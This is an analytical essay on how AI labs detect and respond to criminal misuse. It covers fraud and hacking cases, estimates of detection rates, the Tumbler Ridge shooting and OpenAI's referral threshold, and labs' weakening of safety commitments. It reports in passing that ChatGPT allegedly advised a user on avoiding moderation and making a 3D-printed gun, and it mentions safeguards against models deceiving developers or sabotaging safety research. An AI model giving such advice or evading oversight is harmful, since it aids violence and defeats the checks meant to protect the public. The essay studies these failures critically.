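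Deceiving lonely people with fake profiles is an old fraud, but on the dating apps Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If one worker could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to match that. By OpenAI's description, this is an old method that moves faster, but people on the apps also faced thousands more fake profiles than the studio could otherwise have staffed.

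Some of Anthropic's hacking cases go further. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. That looks like a new capability for this person, though a skilled hacker might have found the flaw without help.

The products and dates also differ. OpenAI's cases from October 2025 mostly involved people who asked ChatGPT for text or code and used it elsewhere. In 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study, the user had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself. Models also improved a great deal between the two reports, so OpenAI's statement may have been right in 2025 and wrong a year later. But OpenAI's 2026 reports still describe scammers using AI alongside ordinary websites, advertisements and social media accounts, so the statement still seems fairly accurate for fraud.

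Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Guru and colleagues found that an offender's technical skill had only a weak correlation ($r=0.28$) with the rest of the risk score. This suggests that unskilled people can now do worrying things with Claude, but the study can't show how much harm they would have done without it.

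Both companies have an interest in how their reports are read. OpenAI has reason to stress that its models gave criminals nothing new. Anthropic argues that its strongest models need restricted access, and evidence of growing danger supports that argument. Both accounts may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to look at the cases more than the summaries.

### The missing total

None of these reports shows what share of offenders the lab catches. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse Anthropic detects. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month. Those could be nearly all the networks misusing its products or a tiny fraction of them.

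OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. To calculate this, the company must have estimated how often scammers use ChatGPT, but it published only the ratio. It can count only the scam use it recognises, so if it misses half, the true ratio is at most 1.5 to 1.

Labs have legitimate reasons to be careful with such numbers. A rise in bans could mean more crime or better monitoring, and readers might easily draw the wrong conclusion. More fundamentally, the numbers leave out criminal users the lab hasn't detected.

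A second, independent list can help estimate how complete the first one is. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab finds 400 offenders on its product. Outside researchers find 50, without help from the lab, and 10 people are on both lists. The lab therefore found 10 of the outsiders' 50, or 20%. If it found the same share of all offenders, the total is

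$$N=\frac{400\times 50}{10}=2{,}000.$$

The lab missed about 1,600 of them. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 10 matches out of 50. The usual 95% range for the lab's share is about 10% to 34%, which puts the total between about 1,200 and 4,000.

The calculation also needs four assumptions:

1. Both lists cover the same product, period and types of crime, and everyone on them is really an offender. To estimate $d$, the share of offenders past the safeguards whom the lab notices, both lists should include only people who got useful help.
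2. Someone can match the lists correctly. Criminals use false names and several accounts. If researchers recognised only five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 4,000.
3. The lists are independent, so appearing on one doesn't make a person more likely to appear on the other.
4. Offenders who are easy for the lab to find are not also easier for outsiders to find.

The third assumption fails if outsiders tip off the lab. Suppose the lab knew about five of the ten shared offenders only from such tips. It then found 395 people by itself, and only five of them are also on the outsiders' list. The estimate becomes 3,950, and the lab's own detection rate falls to 10%. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is the entry on the Mexican theft in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor draws on news coverage,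 which often comes from the labs' threat reports, so a list like this isn't independent either.

The fourth assumption is probably the least realistic. Many of the offenders in the reports were careless, and careless people are easier for everyone to find. A few of the Cambodian scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Someone in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce false political stories named the program "fake_news_3.py". The Mexican attacker left his logs online.

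If another 3,000 offenders are so careful that neither the lab nor the outsiders ever find them, the two lists and the estimate of 2,000 stay the same, but the true total is 5,000 and the lab has found only 8%. So in practice the method is more likely to overstate the share of offenders a lab finds than to understate it, unless outsiders mostly look where the lab can't.

The public cases are far too few and too selective to show what share of criminal users the labs detect. Police and messaging companies may have better lists of criminals. Police who seize a fraudster's computer can often see which AI products he used, and could ask the lab whether it had already noticed him. Messaging companies such as WhatsApp remove scammers for reasons unrelated to what they typed into a chatbot.

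A lab could make a first estimate of its detection rate from the tips it already receives. Before acting on each tip, it could record whether its own systems had flagged the account. If they had flagged 10 of the 50 offenders in a year's tips, the estimate would be 20%, and the lab would know which 40 it had missed.

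## What a lab does when it finds a dangerous user

A lab that notices a dangerous user can close the account, tell the police, or do both. In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI closed the account and didn't tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, at least the first time, so the case is mainly a test of the fourth condition, that the lab acts on what it notices and that the action stops the person.

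### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar. According to one of the later lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff then had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but OpenAI did not refer her to the police.

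The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company says it found the second account only after her name became public.

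On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the account (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, so the case fell below the threshold for a referral. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it now. She also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, periodic reviews of the automated detectors' thresholds, and transparency about referrals.

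The letter is vague about when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to help refine them "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. The date matters because OpenAI had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's conversations. If the new criteria took effect in November, for example, the company had three months to recheck recent bans and find a case that it would now refer, but nothing in the letter suggests that anyone rechecked them.

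In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

### What the two sides dispute

| Question | Established | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers see? | Enough to ban the account | A credible threat of gun violence against real people | No credible and imminent planning |
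| Who decided against telling the police? | OpenAI made no referral | The team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators | The head of that team had no part in the decision |
| Could a banned user return? | Yes, she opened a second account | OpenAI's protections were inadequate and unenforced | It has promised better detection |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | The complete logs are not yet public | It engaged with her violent fantasies | It refused more than 1,800 times |

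The most serious allegation concerns the second question. Plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him overruled them. The plaintiffs also say that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations had played no part.

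In the statement, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but doesn't deny that some staff wanted to call the police, which the Wall Street Journal had reported months earlier. If an executive overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, OpenAI needs to give them more independence. If managers honestly applied the threshold, the threshold was the problem. OpenAI's promises in February mostly address the second possibility.

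The wording of the threshold may have mattered less than how people interpreted it. According to The Next Web, the employees who wanted a referral saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* used nearly the same words, stating that the company might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Those for and against a referral probably disagreed about whether this user's conversations met that description, and outsiders could not have settled that by reading the published rule.

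### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

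OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the facts involve local police, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

The province itself sued in California on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report. She also said the company had refused to give the province the chat records, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In its complaint, the province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

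A call to the police in June 2025 could have prevented the crime, but nobody can know whether it would have. The police would have had eight months, which is plenty of time to visit the user and look into her access to guns. But she could also have waited until they lost interest.

On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted conversations secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in arguing for secrecy, OpenAI had cited the police investigation, a federal law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found none of these sufficient and noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy. She allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and practical guidance on making weapons. The two sides still have to argue over the complete logs.

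Four days later, a less redacted version of another OpenAI motion became public. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says the company had filed it weeks before. In the motion, OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's conversations.

A California court could rule for OpenAI because the cases belong in Canada or because OpenAI had no duty to report. Neither ruling would require the court to consider whether the June 2025 decision was a good one, so a win would not show that OpenAI's threshold was sound.

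In the motion, OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behaviour. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a series of cautious answers, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. Mother Jones, an American magazine, had reported that ChatGPT gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny that ChatGPT gave such advice.

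OpenAI presents the 1,800 refusals as evidence in its favour, and they do show that the model often recognised what she was asking for. But a long series of refusals is also a warning about the user. If many of them came on the second account, the model was repeatedly refusing a banned user while the company didn't know she was back. She also appears to have moved her activity to another product rather than given it up, and OpenAI would have had much less chance of noticing anything there.

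### Florida and the question of knowledge

The other well-known shooting case differs in what the company knew. The man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the case, and the state sued the company in June 2026, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe.

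A woman has brought a separate private suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

If OpenAI is right about what it could have known, the Florida shooting doesn't show how it acts on what it knows, and any failure would have been in blocking or detection. OpenAI can't use the same defence for Tumbler Ridge, where its own staff had read the conversations. But a company that monitors its users less carefully can more easily claim it could not have known, so a court that accepts this defence should ask what monitoring the company had in place.

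OpenAI also faces a stalking suit in California. In stalking cases, a lab can learn of the danger from the victim, who often knows who is harassing her and can report him. The lab then doesn't have to pick him out from hundreds of millions of users, but it does need someone to read the complaint, check the account and answer her. The risk of false alarms is a much weaker excuse for inaction when a named person has sent in evidence.

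### Why a lab can't report every alarm

The main argument for caution is that even an accurate detector can flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. Suppose a lab has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. Its detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 900 planners and about a million other people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous.

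More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of users who are planning violence, $s$ the share of them whom the detector catches and $f$ the share of other users whom it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When $\pi$ is one in a million, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Catching all the planners instead of 90% of them would hardly change that. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more but still leave about 100,000 innocent people flagged.

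The example also understates the number of false alarms because it counts each user once. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users every month, the lab would have about 12 million false alarms a year.

No police force could use a list like that, so labs have people review flagged conversations before contacting the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police if the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

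Suppose that the first reviewers pass on 80% of the real planners and 1% of the others, and that the experts then refer 80% of the remaining planners and 10% of the others. (These figures are invented too. The experts' error rate is higher because the people who reach them are the ones who look most dangerous.)

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
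| All users | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Referred by experts | 576 | 1,000 | 37% |

The police now get about 1,600 names, and more than a third of them are planners. But the process misses 424 of the 1,000 planners, including 324 whom staff reviewed and decided not to report. Even a lab that reviews carefully will therefore sometimes read a future killer's messages and do too little, so one such case does not prove that the threshold was wrong.

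The lab could instead refer everyone the first reviewers passed on to the experts. Suppose referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack a quarter of the time. Referring the experts' final list would then prevent 144 attacks and send the police to 1,000 innocent people, while referring the longer list would prevent 180 attacks and send them to 10,000. The longer list prevents 36 more attacks but adds 9,000 needless police visits, or 250 for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept 250 needless visits to prevent a school shooting, but some would not if the visits were often frightening or dangerous.

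This arithmetic is a good defence against the demand that labs report everything their detectors flag, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time OpenAI chose not to call the police, about a dozen people had reportedly read the flagged conversations, and some of them thought the danger was real. The relevant figure was how many users looked as dangerous as this user did after a similar review. OpenAI presumably has that number, or could work it out.

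### Human review and its costs

Checking a million alarms at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 100 people. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the people who do this work as "a tiny group" that cannot keep up.

A bigger team would catch more, but it would also read more private conversations. In the example, strangers look at the messages of a million innocent people to find 900 dangerous ones. Those messages may be about a marriage, an illness or a crime novel. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work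 under confidentiality rules.

OpenAI therefore faces lawsuits both for reading too much and for reporting too little. Public reaction has also been divided. Al-Sibai wrote in the online magazine Futurism that people were "incensed" when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. Six months later, Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain why it had not reported a user to the police.

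A false report can do a lot of harm. Police may arrive armed at the home of someone who is mentally ill, or who was writing a thriller. In some countries, a report could expose a user to a government that treats political anger as terrorism. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to see a doctor. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

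*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a referral that led to a man's detention in Brazil. The man, a 36-year-old farmer, had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

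OpenAI links to the case as evidence that its referrals make a difference. It may well be right, since this one could have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable, because investigators need the full conversation to tell whether a user made a threat unprompted or after weeks of encouragement from the chatbot.

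Labs also have options between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI can notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, and in April it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In October, it said ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. These measures do less harm when the alarm is false, so a lab can use them on much weaker evidence. But the parent or friend notified may be the intended victim, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

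Banning a user without a referral keeps the lab's product out of the crime only if the user stays away. The user also learns that somebody has noticed, the lab can no longer see later warning signs, and nobody outside the company learns anything. A ban may be enough to stop a fraudster who needs the product, but a person planning a shooting can carry it out without a chatbot.

### The duty to warn

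American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The main exception relevant here comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court ruled that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

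OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty to warn", and it has some good points. A therapist is trained and knows a few dozen patients over months or years, whereas a lab has hundreds of millions of users and often doesn't know who they are. OpenAI also says a therapist's duty applies only when the patient threatens a "readily identifiable person". If Van Rootselaar never named a victim or a school, even a therapist might have had no legal duty to warn anyone.

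The plaintiffs can answer that the number of users is irrelevant once staff have picked one out and discussed her case. OpenAI had also set up a procedure for this decision and brought in experts, so it can hardly call the task unfamiliar. And unlike a therapist, the company made the product she was allegedly using to plan violence. The aiding and abetting claim depends more on that last point than on any duty to warn.

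Courts would have to be careful about what triggers the duty. If a lab is liable only for dangers its staff have noticed, its safest legal course is to have fewer staff looking, and OpenAI would be penalized for having reviewed the account in June 2025. If a lab is also liable for dangers it ought to have noticed, it has a reason to read as much as possible and report anyone who seems at all suspicious, which could produce the million false alarms.

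US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, which shows that such a rule can work. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Reporting this material is easier because it is itself illegal, so nobody has to predict what the user will do. Violent intentions are much harder to define in a statute. A law could still require labs to refer cases that meet a stated standard, and it could protect labs from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith.

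Bond quotes Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, who thinks labs shouldn't be left to regulate themselves here. Marple complains that only the companies that profit from the products check the safety systems.

### OpenAI's rule and its figures

OpenAI's published rule has become firmer since 2025. In August 2025, the company said it "may" refer an imminent threat. By April 2026, it said that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, and that a user need not have mentioned the target, means and timing. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the April post for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other specific case.

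The rule still includes the word "imminent", but the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. Yet O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer that account. Either OpenAI's reviewers use the word more loosely than most people would, or the internal criteria differ from the published summary. Readers of the summary alone can't predict which cases the company will refer.

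In response to the Claude Code extortion campaign, Anthropic shared technical details with partners, which could help them recognise the same attacker. This makes sense for hacking, because other companies can block an address or a piece of malware. Sharing details with other companies would do little to stop a planned shooting, because hardly anyone except the police or the people around the user can intervene.

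OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is the main public evidence that it applies its rule. Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries and agencies were involved, how many cases concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The Canadian government can't tell from the figure how many referrals went to Canadian police, although O'Leary had promised it transparency about reporting.

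Even the Brazilian example isn't one of the 200. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police arrested him in June, before the quarter began.

Without a comparison, 200 referrals could be too many or too few. The lab in the worked example refers about 1,600 people. A lab with a much stricter threshold could refer 200 and be right about nearly all of them, but a careless lab could also refer 200 people almost at random. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to include data on how well the safeguards work. The company has not said which data, and, as Rijo notes, it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful".

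### What an outsider would need

An outsider has to judge whether the threshold is sound, meaning that it strikes a reasonable balance between missed attacks and false reports, and whether the lab applies it. Someone could check most of this without making any user's conversations public. The lab would have to provide:

1. The full internal criteria, with the date of every change and some invented cases that show where the line is.
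2. The number of people at each stage, from automated flags through bans for violence to referrals, broken down by country.
3. The time between the first flag and the referral.
4. What the police found, including how many reports they considered unfounded.
5. A record of who made each decision, and of every case in which a manager overruled the reviewers.
6. The known misses: attackers who turned out to have had an account, and what the lab had seen.

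The fifth item would do much to settle the dispute over who overruled whom at OpenAI. For the sixth, police could routinely ask the large labs about an attacker's accounts after a serious attack. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only because it searched after her name became public.

Police feedback covers only the people whom the lab reported, so somebody also has to look at the cases just below the threshold to find out whether it is too high. An independent panel could read, say, 100 files from 2025 in which OpenAI banned a user for violence but did not call the police. Van Rootselaar's file would be among them, with the details changed so that nobody recognised it, because almost anyone who knows how the case ended will find the warning signs obvious.

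If the panel would have referred her and only a handful of the others, OpenAI missed a case that stood out. If it would have referred her and 80 others, OpenAI's old threshold was far stricter than the panel's, and catching her would have meant many more police visits. If it would not have referred her, OpenAI's decision was reasonable given what its staff could see at the time, even though the result was terrible.

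Testing whether banned users can return is simpler. A lab could pay people to get themselves banned and then try to open new accounts, using methods an ordinary teenager would think of. The share who succeed, and how long they go unnoticed, would show how well bans keep people out. OpenAI has promised to get better at this, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post includes a figure that would show whether it has.

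## Whether a lab keeps to rules it can rewrite

OpenAI's promises after Tumbler Ridge, like the labs' other rules, are useful only if the company that made them keeps them when they become expensive. This is the fifth of the six conditions, and it is hard to test because a lab that finds a rule inconvenient rarely has to break it. It can change the rule or decide that it meant something else.

### Why such a promise is weak evidence

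The argument against relying on the labs' frameworks has five steps:

1. A promise tells outsiders something about a lab's future conduct only if labs that intend to keep it are more likely to make it than labs that don't.
2. A lab that can change its promise whenever it likes risks little by making one.
3. If the lab also decides what the promise means and whether it has complied, it may never need to change the text.
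4. The lab has most reason to use these powers when keeping the promise would be expensive, which is also when outsiders most need the promise to hold.
5. The labs have all of these powers over their frameworks.

If all five steps are right, a framework alone is weak evidence that a lab will accept a large cost to prevent misuse.

To illustrate the first step with invented numbers, suppose half of all labs would keep a costly promise and half wouldn't. If every lab in the first group and 90% of those in the second make the promise, a lab that makes it has a 53% chance of keeping it, up only slightly from 50%. If insincere promises were so risky that only 20% of the second group made one, the chance would be 83%.

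Four things can make a lab's promise stronger. The lab can make a sacrifice for it in advance, for example by turning away customers before anyone forces it to. It can word the promise clearly enough that everyone would recognise a breach. There can be a penalty for a breach, and someone outside the lab's control who would find out about it.

Clarity, penalties and witnesses depend on one another. Let $G$ be what a lab gains by breaking a rule, $w$ the chance that an outsider notices, and $k$ the chance that the wording is clear enough to establish the breach. Let $F$ be the fine and $R$ the damage to the lab's reputation. A lab that cared only about money would break the rule whenever

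$$G > w\,k\,(F+R).$$

If nobody can detect a breach, or nobody can agree on what the rule meant, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine is. If the lab can rewrite the rule first, there is no breach to punish, and the only penalty is any harm the rewrite does to the lab's reputation.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because that loss of reputation may be large. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab that publicly dropped a popular promise could lose staff to its rivals.

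A promise can also change what a lab does, even if outsiders can't enforce it and it proves little to them. Anthropic calls its policy an "internal forcing function" and credits it with the classifiers the company built against chemical and biological weapons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) spelled out what would happen in that case. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026, and the current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

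| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model on sale lacks the safeguards it needs | Use interim measures that give the same assurance; failing that, "de-deploy the model" and offer a weaker one | "Strongly consider" a pause |
| If a model in training needs better protection against theft | "Pause training" until the protection is in place | "Strongly consider" a pause |
| What obliges the company to delay | Its own failure to meet the standard | A clear lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk |
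| Who interprets the policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, or the chief executive | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from those two people and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Both remaining obligations to delay apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which roughly means models that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. A model could be extremely useful to someone making a biological weapon without triggering either obligation.

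Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against such weapons, so the new version didn't by itself make Claude more helpful to criminals. But that version no longer states a consequence if those protections turn out to be inadequate.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

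The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic could not expect them to impose similar rules on its rivals. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

The policy adds that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This resembles the displacement argument, applied to labs instead of criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

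These reasons are much stronger for future dangers than for present ones. Anthropic says it met its standard for weapons misuse on its own and "at reasonable costs". The difficulty of keeping out the world's best state hackers is not a reason for the company to stop promising to withdraw a model whose safeguards fail against a chemistry graduate.

The company deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher standards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also published its reasons and a record of the differences.

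Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. It concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

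A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Anthropic's board could always release the company from its commitments, as anyone who read the section on policy changes would have known, but the employees' assurances apparently left a different impression.

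Anthropic changed its rule by the procedure it had published, and nothing in the public record shows it secretly breaking the old one. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken, and that some have stopped giving any weight to labs' safety commitments. Those reactions go too far, but outsiders need promises in order to predict what a lab will do, and someone who relied on the old promise in 2025 to predict what Anthropic would do in 2027 would have been wrong.

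An earlier, less noticed change supports the argument better. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to a model, version 2.2 of its safety policy took effect and narrowed the threats that the stricter security had to withstand. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders.

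Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which a shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft by an employee. Still, a lab that relaxes a standard in the month it first has to meet it should expect outsiders to wonder whether it found the reasoning to fit the deadline.

Employees are the people most likely to notice if a lab breaks its own rules. Anthropic lets them report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But since July 2026, it has promised to show the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The company gives its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons. Most employees still get a lightly redacted version,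 but fewer people can now check whether the redacted parts matter.

Version 3 also introduced public goals, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding". One was to build an automated system that could match the combined participants in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal bears directly on misuse, and reaching it shows that a lab may do what it says without being obliged to. But Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal, and it judged the result itself.

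The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. One of the index's expert reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

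In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said this rating required special safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

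The safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, not to stop customers from committing crimes. But the dispute was the first public test of whether a lab could be wrong about its own framework, and the lab would have the same power to interpret its rules on misuse.

OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when a high hacking risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company had no definitive test for it, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

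The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous at all.

A customer who read the framework in January could not have predicted OpenAI's decision, whether the Midas Project or OpenAI is right about the rule. On the Midas Project's account, OpenAI broke the rule and then reinterpreted it. On OpenAI's account, it followed the rule, but the rule's meaning became public only when the model was released. In the formula above, $k$ was low, and OpenAI got the benefit of the doubt over an unclear sentence it had written itself.

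When a clause in an insurance policy is unclear, courts often read it against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have written it better. A lab could likewise follow the stricter of two reasonable readings of its framework until it has published a correction. This would sometimes cause needless delays, but it would give the lab a strong reason to write clearly. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would instead follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and aim to clarify the wording next time.

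### Restraint that cost something

Labs have also given up commercial advantages. Amodei writes that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue, or much of its lead over competitors, "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Several examples are public.

The example most relevant to crime is Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Many companies and many criminals would presumably have paid for unrestricted access.

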